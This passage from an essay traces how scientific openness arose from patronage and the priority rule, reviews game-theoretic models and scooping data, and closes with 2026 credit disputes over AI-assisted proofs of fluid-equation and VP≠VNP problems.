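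In his 2001 essay, David takes this result from a model by the economist Lars Stole and gives no figures for what scholars earned. He adds that Europe had so many competing courts because feudalism had left political power divided, and he contrasts Europe with imperial China, which had the talent but a single political authority. The contrast is a weak test of his explanation because Europe and China differed in so many other ways.

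### Academies and a journal

A scholar's arrangement with a prince could end when the prince died, but an academy could outlast its founder. Of the roughly 2,500 learned societies founded in Europe between 1500 and 1800, at least 700 date from the sixteenth century, and most of those had little to do with science. In *The Historical Origins of 'Open Science'*, David (2008) argues that scientists adopted a form of organisation that humanists, the scholars of classical literature, had already developed. He rejects the idea that the cost of new instruments forced scientists to organise.

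Charles II gave the Royal Society its charters in 1662 and 1663, and Louis XIV's minister Colbert set up the Paris academy in 1666. By 1793 governments had recognised about seventy more scientific societies on these models. Networks of correspondents had helped princes identify good scholars, and academies did the same for governments. Members heard one another's claims, watched demonstrations and elected the people they respected, so a government could support good scholars without having to understand their work. In the nineteenth century German universities competed for eminent researchers in a similar way.

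The Royal Society's secretary, Henry Oldenburg, began publishing the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665. Like an anagram, printing a discovery in a journal established its date before many witnesses, but it also revealed the discovery. This required the author to trust the editor. On 30 January 1675 Huygens sent Oldenburg an anagram describing his new watch, in which a spiral spring controlled the balance wheel. Oldenburg replied on 12 February that he had shown it to their friends, who were eager to see the invention. Eight days later Huygens sent a short description and allowed him to print it. The three weeks of secrecy had protected Huygens during the riskiest part of publishing, between telling the editor and appearing in print.

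Robert Hooke, the Society's experimenter, was in dispute with Huygens and distrusted the Society's register of discoveries. That October he printed a list of his inventions at the back of a book, four of them as anagrams, and he never gave the solutions to some of these. Isaac Newton used Oldenburg in a similar way, to send Leibniz an anagram about his new calculus. Leibniz learned that Newton had a method but not what it was.

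Biagioli found no sign that anyone still used ciphers to claim priority in the eighteenth century. A quarrel in the 1840s over the discovery of Neptune shows how far publication had replaced them. The English mathematician John Couch Adams had calculated where an unknown planet must be and had told the Astronomer Royal and a few people in Cambridge, but the Frenchman Urbain Le Verrier published first. The French physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot told Adams that the discovery belonged to the man "who proclaimed and published it to all". The Scottish physicist David Brewster protested that Adams would still have been the discoverer if he had locked his result in a sealed packet, a rule that academies had once accepted.

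### Earlier openness, later secrecy

The historian Pamela Long found little evidence that craftsmen in antiquity kept secrets, which complicates David's account of openness as a break with a long-dominant ethos of secrecy. According to Wakefield's review of her book, *Pamela O. Long, Openness, Secrecy, Authorship* (2004), craft secrecy seems to have arisen in medieval cities, together with the idea that a technique could be property. Then, in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, people wrote many works on gunpowder, fortification, sculpture and fountains. This increase in writing began with manuscripts, so printing did not cause it.

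Many artisans published to attract patrons, as Vermeir and Margócsy note. This supports David's view that patrons were important, but suggests that mathematics mattered less than he thought. Fountain builders also wrote about their work, even though a duke could tell whether a fountain worked without a mathematician's help.

Book buyers, as well as patrons, were willing to pay for disclosure. In 1555 a book of medical, cosmetic, metalworking and alchemical recipes appeared under the name of Alessio Piemontese. It went through more than a hundred editions, and printers were still reissuing it in the 1790s. William Eamon, a historian of these "books of secrets", identifies the real author as the humanist Girolamo Ruscelli, who claimed that an "Academy of Secrets" in Naples had tested the recipes in the 1540s. In *The 'Professors of Secrets' and Their Books*, Eamon calls the academy the first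 recorded experimental scientific society, more than a century before the Royal Society. According to the Times Higher Education's *Natural-born charlatans and their pursuit of fortune by fakery*, compilers had "begged, bought, borrowed or stolen" their recipes and hoped both to sell books and to win a prince's support.

Display did not always favour openness. One of Ruscelli's imitators, the Neapolitan nobleman Giambattista della Porta, earned large sums from patrons who wanted his advice, and he told his readers that to make a work seem more wonderful "you must not let the cause be known". The remark comes from the London Review of Books' *Science and the Secrets of Nature*, a review of Eamon's main book, which credits the early Royal Society with a much stronger commitment to publicity. A prince who wanted to astonish his guests had to show them the marvel but not explain it. If patrons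 had been the only audience, della Porta's way of working might have succeeded as well as Galileo's. Explanation became worthwhile because other experts had to be convinced.

Biagioli's research shows how much secrecy survived among people who did publish. He thinks scholars used anagrams and sealed notes to protect themselves against the risks of publishing, not because they were committed to secrecy or planned to sell their knowledge. The Moon scientists Mitroff studied defended secrecy as a right, whereas on Biagioli's account a researcher might regret secrecy and still need it for a few weeks. In *Openness versus secrecy?*, Vermeir (2012) adds that openness and secrecy often work together, as when mathematicians published a problem but kept the solution secret.

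In 1691 the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli announced that he had found the curve of a bent elastic beam. He printed the answer in cipher, invited others to find it and promised to publish by the harvest festival. Nobody solved the problem or the cipher, and Bernoulli took three years to publish, during which he found about fifty properties of the curve. But everyone knew what he was hiding and expected him to reveal it. Del Ferro's solution, by contrast, became public only because other people got hold of it.

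### Openness as a bargain

If David is right, openness began as part of a bargain in which rulers gave scholars a living and scholars brought them renown by publishing. Such a bargain is likely to change when the people paying want something else. David observes that they now care more about the practical power of knowledge than about the ornamental value of having famous scholars, and a sponsor who wants exclusive use of a result has a reason to pay researchers to keep it secret. The number of patrons also matters. A researcher whose field has only one funder can't look elsewhere for better terms, as Galileo could at other courts.

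This history led David to warn that people can lose openness and keep scientific method, because the method does not produce openness by itself. David (2004), in *Understanding the emergence of 'open science' institutions*, calls open science a fragile cultural legacy, and David (2014), in *The Republic of Open Science*, judges it less able to sustain itself than commercial research and more exposed to shifts in government policy. He was somewhat encouraged that academic researchers responded to threats to their access to data by building their own tools for sharing before funders required it. That response is hard to explain if scientists merely do what their patrons pay for, though researchers who need other people's data also have a selfish reason to keep it available.

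People may follow a practice today for reasons other than those that started it. A student who learns to publish from teachers who despise concealment may come to despise it too, even without a prince to please. David's argument also allows that the scholars of 1610 were sincere. He explains why rulers funded people who disclosed their work, and some of those people may have disclosed it gladly. Patronage would then have favoured both sincere believers in openness and calculating ones, and both would have passed on the habit of disclosure.

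Writers' own statements from the period are not much help in telling their motives apart. Alessio Piemontese, for example, wrote that he had always guarded his secrets and was now revealing them for the benefit of the world, but he was an invented author.

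## How credit for being first rewards publication

Renaissance scholars built a reputation among other scholars partly because patrons paid those who had one. Merton thought that reputation had become the basic reward in modern science. In a 1957 paper on quarrels over priority, he proposed that scientists work above all for recognition from qualified colleagues. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), he described publication as an exchange in which a scientist gives a finding to everyone, and everyone who uses it credits the scientist.

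### What a scientist gets for a finding

The most common form of recognition is a citation. Medals, election to learned societies and named professorships rank higher, followed by the Nobel Prize and laws or constants named after a scientist. The highest is having a whole era named after one person, as in "Newtonian" physics. Merton argued that a scientist's other rewards, such as income, promotion and better equipment, follow from recognition. Colleagues can only recognise work they know about, so a finding kept secret brings no reward. He added that the system therefore doesn't rely on scientists being naturally altruistic.

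The exchange of findings for credit fails if people use a finding without saying where it came from, so scholars treat plagiarism as theft. Merton noted that even Karl Marx, who wanted to abolish private ownership of factories, was passionate about an author's right to his own words.

Usually only the first person to publish a discovery gets credit for it. The French physicist François Arago, whom Merton quoted in 1957, said that questions of priority "may depend on weeks, on days, on hours, on minutes". Merton argued that vanity alone did not explain the resulting quarrels, because modest scientists got drawn into them too, and friends and colleagues with nothing to gain often argued hardest. He concluded that scientists regard credit as a matter of justice. This is good evidence that they believe in a right to recognition, but they could believe in that right without believing in a duty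 to share.

Merton also argued that famous scientists get too much credit for a piece of work and unknown ones too little, which he called the "Matthew effect" after a Gospel verse about the rich getting richer. The geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby published two papers back to back that they regarded as a single joint work. Other scientists cited the one with Lewontin's name first about 525 times and the one with Hubby's name first about 310 times. Lewontin was then much better known to the population geneticists who read the papers. Part of the gap may exist because Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results, but the two men blamed the Matthew effect. If they were right, unknown scientists gain less from publishing than famous ones do.

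### Paying for work that outsiders can't judge

Economists have used this exchange of credit for disclosure to explain why science is organized as it is. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, started from the difficulty of supervising research. A funder who sees no results can't easily tell whether the scientist was lazy or unlucky, and a scientist who does find something can keep it from the public. Rewarding the first to publish helps with both problems. It ties the reward to a finding that colleagues can check, instead of to effort, which the funder can't observe, and the scientist has to reveal the finding to get credit for it.

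If only the first person to make a discovery were rewarded, a scientist could work well for years, come second, and earn nothing. Most scientists therefore get a salary, with additional rewards for discoveries.

Dasgupta and David thought that science and technology differ mainly in their reward systems. Technologists earn money from their knowledge by keeping it secret or owning it, while scientists put theirs in the public domain. Markets are bad at producing things that anyone can use for free, so scientists need subsidies. They had already argued in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985) that public money would always be necessary to sustain "the scientific attitude".

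Dasgupta and David also saw drawbacks. Scientists care who makes a discovery, but the public doesn't, so rival laboratories may spend money on the same problem merely to decide who gets the credit. Dasgupta and David thought that because scientists deal with one another repeatedly, they develop norms that limit the damage. They considered the arrangement delicate and warned that even minor reforms, such as making it easier to move research from universities into industry, might do unintended harm.

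They also noticed that the priority rule gives scientists conflicting incentives. It rewards disclosure, but it also creates what they called an "individualistic competitive urge to win priority races", which gives scientists a reason not to help their competitors.

### Why scientists might need a contract

Michael Strevens's account centres on this conflict. Before scientists make a discovery, the priority rule rewards them for hoarding data, techniques and half-formed ideas. He wrote that their interests and the public's appear "diametrically opposed" at that stage.

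Suppose, using invented numbers, that two laboratories want the same discovery, which is worth 1 in credit. If both hide their progress, there is a 50 per cent chance that one of them succeeds, so each can expect 0.25. If both share, the chance rises to 70 per cent and each can expect 0.35. If only one shares, the chance is 60 per cent, but the secretive laboratory knows the progress of both and can expect 0.45, while the open one can expect 0.15. Each laboratory does better by hiding, whatever the other does (0.45 is more than 0.35, and 0.25 is more than 0.15). Both therefore hide and end up worse off than if they had shared, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

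Strevens concluded that self-interested scientists would all be willing to sign a contract that made everyone share. According to Heesen, Strevens called this a "Hobbesian vindication" of the norm, after Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people would accept a ruler to escape a war of all against all. The argument explains why scientists would want a norm of sharing, but it doesn't fully explain how the norm survives, since each scientist would still gain by quietly breaking it.

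### Credit for each step

Many discoveries come in steps, though, and a scientist can publish a step. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory of the laser before anyone had built one. Heesen notes that they then lost the race to build it, at least partly because their paper spurred other teams on. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960. But publishing the theory was hardly a sacrifice for Townes, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1964 for work that had led to the laser.

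Whether a laboratory gains by publishing a step depends on how much credit the step earns. In a simple model, two equally fast laboratories, A and B, work through a project with two steps that take equally long on average. The first to publish step one gets credit c, and the first to publish step two gets credit 1, so c = 0.5 means that step one is worth half as much as step two. Whenever both laboratories are working, each is equally likely to be the next to finish its current step, however long it has spent on it. Laboratory A has just finished step one, and B is still working on it.

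If A publishes, it gets c immediately. B can now skip step one, so the two start step two together and A has an even chance of winning it. Publishing therefore yields c + 1/2 on average.

If A hides the result, it can begin step two while B is still on step one. Half the time A finishes step two before B finishes step one, publishes everything and collects 1 + c. Otherwise B finishes step one first. If B then publishes it, B takes the credit c and A again has an even chance at step two, which is worth 1/2. Hiding therefore yields (1/2)(1 + c) + (1/2)(1/2), or 3/4 + c/2, on average. This is less than the c + 1/2 A gets from publishing when c is more than 1/2, so A should publish if step one is worth more than half as much as step two.

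Now suppose A expects B to hide step one too, no matter what. If B catches up, A can still win c, because nobody has claimed it, and the two laboratories race on equal terms for 1 + c. Hiding therefore yields (1/2)(1 + c) + (1/4)(1 + c), or (3/4)(1 + c). Publishing yields more only when c is greater than 1.

| What A does with step one | c = 0.4 | c = 0.8 | c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes it | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
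| Hides it, expecting B to publish | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Hides it, expecting B to hide | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.65 |

When c lies between 1/2 and 1, A should do whatever it expects B to do. Secrecy still can't sustain itself in this range, because B wants credit too. Take c = 0.8 and suppose that A has been hiding. When B finishes step one, it can expect 1.3 from publishing and 0.9 (half of 1.8) from hiding, so it will publish. If A can work this out, it should publish before B gets the chance.

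The same holds if neither laboratory can see how far the other has got. Each must then allow for the possibility that its rival has already finished step one and might claim it, and publishing is the better choice whenever c is more than 1/2, whatever the rival plans to do. When c is between 1/2 and 1, secrecy lasts only if A believes, usually wrongly, that B would hide a result even when publishing would serve B better.

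Publishing becomes even more attractive as the number of rivals grows. If n equally fast laboratories are racing and the others publish as they go, A should publish step one whenever c is more than 1/n. With ten laboratories, step one need only be worth more than a tenth as much as step two, because nine other groups are about to claim it. Anderson's survey seems to suggest the opposite, since scientists who called their field competitive reported less adherence to the norms. But the survey covered far more than the publication of finished results, and each step in this race is by definition publishable.

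### Heesen's general result

The example is a small case of what Heesen calls the Intermediate Results Game, which can have any number of scientists and steps. Some scientists may be faster than others, and some steps harder. His condition for sharing is that later steps don't earn more credit, relative to the time they take, than earlier ones. In the two-laboratory race that means c must be at least 1, which is stricter than necessary. When the condition holds, everyone who wants as much credit as possible publishes each step immediately. The operations researcher Siddhartha Banerjee and colleagues had already shown that nobody could gain by being the only one to stop sharing. Heesen (2017), in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game*, proved that anyone who did so would lose credit, and that no other pattern of behaviour is stable.

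In one of his examples, two steps earn 16 units of credit each and one scientist works three times as fast as the other. If both publish each step as they finish it, the faster can expect 24 units and the slower 8. Hiding step one would cut the slower scientist's expected credit to 5.75, even though she might seem to have the most to gain from secrecy.

Openness fails in another example, where two equally fast scientists face a second step that takes a third as long as the first and still earns 16 units. If both publish step one, each expects 16 units. If only one hides it, she expects 17 and the other expects 15. Both therefore hide it, and each still expects 16, but other scientists wait longer to learn step one.

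Heesen thinks science sometimes gives a bonus for finishing, because whoever "puts it all together" can get a large share of the credit. He suggests that anyone who wants more sharing should reward each step according to its difficulty, with no bonus for the last one. That would be hard to arrange because no central body controls scientific fame, although funders and hiring committees could change what they count.

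Scientists could come to share their work without doing any of this arithmetic. Heesen also considers people who mostly repeat what they did last time, occasionally try the alternative, and keep to it if it earned them more credit. He proved that under his condition such people will, in the long run, share nearly all the time, provided that they experiment rarely enough. He uses this to explain both how sharing might have begun and why it lasts, and points out that scholars such as Galileo were guarding their priority decades before the first scientific journals. This account is compatible with David's history of patronage, which adds a reason why credit was originally worth having.

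Building on this result, Bright and Heesen call the incentive to share a "cornerstone" of academic research and "at best incidental" to commercial research. They propose that work is scientific to the extent that other researchers can access, use and evaluate it. This excludes alchemists with secret journals and much of what drug companies do. Oddly, it also means that Cavendish's unpublished experiments would not count as science until somebody found them. Bright and Heesen can probably accept this consequence, because they mainly want a standard for criticising commercial research.

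### Writing for the next generation

Credit depends on later researchers as well as on current rivals in these races, because a paper that nobody builds on earns little recognition. *Disclosure or secrecy?* (Mukherjee and Stern, 2009) models this with overlapping generations of researchers, each of which decides whether to disclose what it knows to the next. In the model, the return from disclosing a finding depends partly on whether later researchers use it, while the return from keeping it secret is the same whatever they do.

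Suppose that secrecy is worth 1 to a researcher, and disclosure is worth 0.6, plus another 0.8 if the next generation openly builds on the work. A researcher will disclose if they think the probability of this is more than one half, but not if they expect the next generation to work in secret and so cite nobody. Unlike the race between two laboratories, this situation can sustain either openness or secrecy. Researchers who disclose because they expect their successors to be open also leave them more to build on than researchers who keep quiet.

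In Mukherjee and Stern's model, scientists who share only out of self-interest might not return to publishing after a company stops paying their laboratory for secrecy, even though the old rewards are back. Publishing would benefit them only if they expected the next generation to take up their work, and after a long enough period of secrecy they may have no reason to expect that. A temporary change in incentives could therefore cost a field its openness, and reversing the change might not be enough to restore it.

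A moderate rise in the rewards for secrecy need not end openness, because researchers who expect their successors to use their work still do better by disclosing it. In the example, a researcher who was sure the next generation would use the work would still publish even if secrecy became worth 1.3.

### What the models leave out

These results assume that a scientist either publishes a finding or hides it, but a scientist can also publish a finding and hold back the know-how that makes it usable. In the two-laboratory race, suppose that A publishes step one in enough detail to get the credit but not enough for B to skip the work. A collects c and keeps its lead, which gives it a 3/4 chance of winning step two. Its total is c + 3/4, which is better than either full publication or secrecy, whatever c is. Left to themselves, people who care only about credit will therefore publish as little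 as the journal will accept. Referees and colleagues can demand more, but then their demands, rather than the race for priority, are keeping science open.

Strevens raised a similar objection. If credit for publishable results is all that makes scientists share, he wrote, raw data and details of method "will remain hidden". Heesen answers that scientists mostly keep such things to themselves, so there may be no norm of sharing them to explain. Where people want such a norm, he suggests giving credit for data and details too. He also grants that Strevens is more realistic in allowing for projects that never succeed. Nobody had worked out whether publishing each step would still benefit scientists if the whole project might fail.

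The races also leave out money. When c is 0.8 and B would publish, A gains 0.15 by publishing, so any commercial value above 0.15 from keeping step one private would reverse the decision. Real companies and scientists can do more than publish a result or keep it private. In *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, Gans, Murray and Stern modelled them as bargaining over whether to keep a result secret, patent it, publish it, or both patent and publish it.

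These models also leave out the harm that publishing can do. A scientist who wants only credit will publish a way to make a virus more dangerous as readily as a way to make a better vaccine, and has more reason to publish when more laboratories are close to the result. A scientist who worried about the harm would have to weigh it against the credit, knowing that a rival might publish anyway.

### Conduct and motive

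A model of this kind shows how people who wanted credit would behave, but it doesn't establish scientists' actual motives, and Heesen doesn't claim that it does.

Wiles and Perelman, who both worked in private for years, show that scientists can act as credit-seekers would while having other motives. Almost all the fame for Fermat's Last Theorem was waiting for whoever finished the proof, so a credit-seeker would have kept quiet about the steps, as Wiles did. But Wiles said that he wanted to avoid spectators. Perelman posted the first part of his proof before the rest, as a credit-seeker in Heesen's game would have done, but he was content for somebody else to finish it and claim the victory. Someone who knew only the dates would have thought both men were following the priority rule.

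Scientists can want credit for unselfish reasons. In 1957 Merton argued that science teaches its members to value originality, and that recognition is how they learn that they have contributed something original. A young scientist who wants to be cited may want to advance, or may want to know whether the work was good. Merton thought this interest in recognition could turn into a desire for fame alone, but did not have to begin that way. If he was right, scientists can learn to want credit and to believe in sharing from the same teachers, and publishing a result satisfies both.

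## How the fear of being scooped leads scientists to keep work secret

The priority rule rewards scientists for publishing finished results, which gives them a reason to keep unfinished work secret. Most of what a scientist knows halfway through a project, such as a promising method or half-checked measurements, earns no credit. In the two-laboratory race, hiding the first step benefited a laboratory only when that step earned little credit compared with the next one. The danger of sharing unfinished work depends on how likely a rival is to finish first and how much credit is left for whoever comes second.

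### How common the fear is

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom found in 1974 that nearly two-thirds of the scientists he surveyed had been scooped at least once in their careers, and that a third were moderately to very concerned about being scooped on their current work (cited in Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom*, 2025). Most scientists can be scooped at some point even if the risk on each project is small. If it were 5 per cent, nearly two-thirds would have been scooped at least once by their twentieth project.

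In structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, fear of being scooped goes together with secrecy. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, surveyed structural biologists, and 80 per cent said they rarely or never circulate a paper before a journal publishes it. Historians of the field explain this by the expense of working out a structure, which a competitor can easily imitate once somebody has paid for the experiments. As a compromise, the field's shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, requires scientists to hand over their data when they publish, but not before.

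### Refusing data after publication

Biologists also withhold the data behind papers they have already published, even though they can no longer be scooped on those papers. Eric Campbell, a health policy researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, led a survey of 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the hundred American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), 47 per cent of the geneticists who had asked another academic for data, materials or information about a published finding had been refused at least once in the previous three years.

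That figure makes refusals seem more common than they were. Campbell and Bendavid (2003) report in *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in the Genetics and the Life Sciences* that scientists refused only 10 per cent of such requests. A geneticist who makes six requests, each with a separate 10 per cent chance of refusal, has a 47 per cent chance of at least one refusal. Still, 28 per cent of geneticists said that refusals had prevented them from confirming published research.

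Only 12 per cent of the geneticists admitted refusing a request. Perhaps a few laboratories with popular materials receive most of the requests, or perhaps people remember being refused better than they remember refusing others.

Of those who had withheld something, 80 per cent said that producing the material took too much effort, 64 per cent that they were protecting a student's or junior colleague's ability to publish, and 53 per cent that they were protecting their own (they could give more than one reason). The Cambridge astronomers who kept quiet about pulsars also said they were protecting a student. That excuse is easier to make than admitting to wanting the next paper oneself, but it may often be true, and a professor who guards data for a student isn't simply being selfish.

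These answers suggest that scientists still fear being scooped after they publish. A dataset can yield several papers, and if a scientist shares it after the first, others may publish the rest before they do.

Campbell and Bendavid also surveyed the heads of 79 university technology transfer offices, which handle patents and licences. Of these, 98.7 per cent agreed that academic scientists should share freely with one another after publication, but only 30.5 per cent thought they should do so before publication. The climate scientists in the earlier survey were divided over sharing before publication.

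### What a scooped scientist loses

It is hard to measure how much being scooped hurts scientists, because those who are beaten often abandon the project and never publish a paper on it. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein got around this by using the Protein Data Bank. Scientists upload a structure shortly after submitting their paper, and the archive keeps it hidden for two to six months, until about the time the paper appears. If two teams upload the same structure before either version becomes public, each finished its work without seeing the other's. The team whose structure comes out first wins the race.

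Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of the projects in their sample. Good teams often lost to weaker ones, and the outcome was hard to predict from a team's experience or standing. Because of this, and because Hill and Stein adjusted for the differences they could observe, the gap between winners and losers is a reasonable estimate of what being first is worth.

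Publishing first brings a smaller advantage than the idea of a winner-take-all race suggests. Scooped projects were 2.6 per cent less likely to be published, and their papers were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. They received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winning papers, so the loser got 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations.

Journal editors seem to impose most of the penalty for being scooped. When Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal, the difference in citations between scooped and winning papers shrank to 4 per cent. Top journals rarely if ever accepted a paper that had been scooped before submission. Some journals now reduce the penalty by still considering scooped papers during a grace period.

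Being scooped also harms scientists' later work. Scooped scientists were about 6 per cent less likely to be adding structures to the archive five years afterwards, and their later papers received 20 per cent fewer citations. The drop in citations was 34 per cent for newcomers and 16 per cent for veterans, so doctoral students have more reason than their supervisors to fear being scooped.

The same data can be used to test Merton's Matthew effect. When two laboratories of similar reputation raced, the winner took about 55 per cent of the citations. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one took 65 per cent, but an obscure one that beat a well-known one took only 46 per cent. Their structures were almost equal in quality by the archive's measures. Reputation thus affected the split more than priority did.

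### Does the penalty match the fear?

Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project, and then that a rival had published the same result in *Science*. The table compares their answers with data from the archive, first for all projects and then for those most like the imagined one, in which the losing team was scooped early and one of the papers appeared in a leading journal.

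| | Biologists' estimate | All projects | Most similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

The biologists were too pessimistic on every measure. Multiplying the risk of being scooped by the resulting loss of citations gives a rough estimate of the average loss per paper, which is about 16 per cent based on the biologists' expectations and around 1 per cent based on the archive.

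Some of this gap may come from different definitions of scooping. The archive counts only rivals who solved nearly the same molecule, whereas a biologist might feel scooped by any paper that made the same point. A more serious problem is that Hill and Stein measured the risk in a field where almost everyone keeps work secret until publication. If biologists shared unfinished structures, rivals might overtake them more often. Secrecy could therefore be part of the reason scooping is rare, even though the low rate makes secrecy seem unnecessary.

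Hill and Stein's data show how much a rival can gain from an early look at another team's work. Teams scooped after running their first experiments but before uploading anything took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped at the last moment. Many broadened the project or moved from describing the structure to explaining what it does, and they were more likely to use the winner's published structure as a template for solving their own. This is good for science, but it also gives a team that is ahead a reason to keep its work secret.

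The fear is exaggerated but not baseless. Better information might calm senior scientists, who lose least from being scooped, but it would do less for someone who needs one paper in a top journal to get a job.

### Secrecy and haste

The Moon scientists Mitroff studied defended secrecy partly because it gave them time to check a result without losing the credit. Hill and Stein's work on the quality of protein structures suggests that secrecy often leaves scientists less time to check. In a secretive field nobody knows how close others are to a result, so anyone working on an important problem has to assume that a rival is about to publish.

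In their model, scientists choose how long to let a project mature. Waiting improves the work but raises the risk that somebody else finishes first. Important problems attract more people, so the model predicts that scientists will rush those most. To test this, Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential from what researchers knew before starting work on it, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 60 per cent more likely to be involved in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

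The link between a protein's importance and poor structure quality was weaker among structures in the archive from publicly funded groups that have little reason to race. Their task is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. The weaker link suggests that important proteins don't have poorer structures only because they are harder to solve. In Hill and Stein's separate survey experiment across several fields, researchers led to believe that a project was very competitive said they would work faster and make fewer checks.

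Later teams eventually repaired most of the damage by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein put the cost of this repeated work at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, which is more than the first teams would have spent by taking their time.

### A rumour about fluids

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether the equations could break down, meaning that a smoothly moving fluid would speed up without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer since 2000, when it made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI proved that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

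About twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved some closely related problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that their main result was a similar breakdown, also with a smooth force, in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They had used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. They also believed they had a proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes but had not finished verifying it.

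OpenAI agreed that the pair's work had set off its own. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company said that on 1 September it heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It then set a powerful new model, still in training, to work on all the open ones and some easier questions. After about 100 agents (copies of the model working together) settled a version of the Euler problem with no outside force, the company moved its effort to Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 agents had a proof by 5 September, 88 hours after the first ones started. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

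The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Millennium problem was wrong, but it was still enough to put them at risk of being scooped. When Huygens printed his anagram about Saturn, other astronomers learned that he had found something but could do little with that knowledge. In 2026, a company that heard a garbled version of the news could work on every likely problem at once and have an answer within the week.

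News of the leak also made Buckmaster and Alpöge hurry. By 22 August they had checked the Euler proof in Lean, a programming language used to verify mathematical proofs, and they meant to spend longer making it readable. Instead they published at once, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop". The proof was correct, but readers got a worse explanation, much as users of the Protein Data Bank get worse structures of the proteins that matter most.

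Both teams had relied on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had spent years on an unfashionable approach and published as they went. By 2023 the two had shown that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force that is not smooth. Both teams then completed the remaining step, making the force smooth, with the help of AI.

Others beat Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa to the last step, partly because the pair had published the earlier ones, but the pair still got a good deal of credit. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to finish the work themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

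### Who was offered the credit

OpenAI said it contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge when it finished its proof, because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It offered to release the results at the same time, recognise their priority in a joint announcement, and show them its prompts and later its proof. It accepted that they were first on the Euler equations with an outside force, and said it did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize.

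Buckmaster gave a less friendly account. He said that he had turned down OpenAI's offers and that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at the company, wanted Alpöge's name left off. In a public reply reported in Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough*, Bubeck wrote that he "could not consider Levent to be an independent academic" after learning that the pair had used Anthropic's models. Buckmaster said the collaboration was personal and involved neither employer.

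The two sides agree, then, on the central point that OpenAI was more willing to share credit with a professor than with a competitor's employee. Under Merton's norm of universalism, an author's employer should not affect the credit they receive. Buckmaster's refusal is fairly good evidence that he was acting on principle, because he gave up a share in one of the most celebrated results of the century. But the principle was fair credit for a colleague, and he might have refused just as firmly without any particular belief in openness.

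### Confiding in an AI company

Buckmaster also wanted to know whether the pair's unpublished work had reached OpenAI's model. Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, which adds that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. The similarity could have arisen without a leak, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, and OpenAI said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Outsiders can't easily check, because only the company can see its own records.

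Scientists have always had to confide in somebody before publishing. Huygens had to trust Oldenburg with his watch design, and the scholars who left sealed notes had to trust the academy. But Oldenburg did not make watches, so he was not a competitor. A scientist who drafts a paper with an AI assistant is showing it to a company that may be working on the same problem, and the company's promise not to look reassures scientists only as far as they trust it.

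### Proofs four hours apart

OpenAI and Anthropic raced each other in November to prove that VP is different from VNP, and both posted proofs. The problem is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. A proof must show that some polynomials, expressions built by adding and multiplying variables, cannot be computed by any efficient sequence of additions and multiplications. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, put the postings about four hours apart. The proofs shared some ideas but differed at several key steps.

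Each company also supplied a computer-checkable version of its proof. OpenAI's models took 17 hours to write one for the Navier–Stokes proof, so whichever company posted second had probably done most of the work before the other published. This is the same kind of race that Hill and Stein studied, in which both teams have finished and whichever releases first wins. With leads this short, a laboratory that wants the credit has no time to present its work at seminars before publishing.

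### Tao's warning

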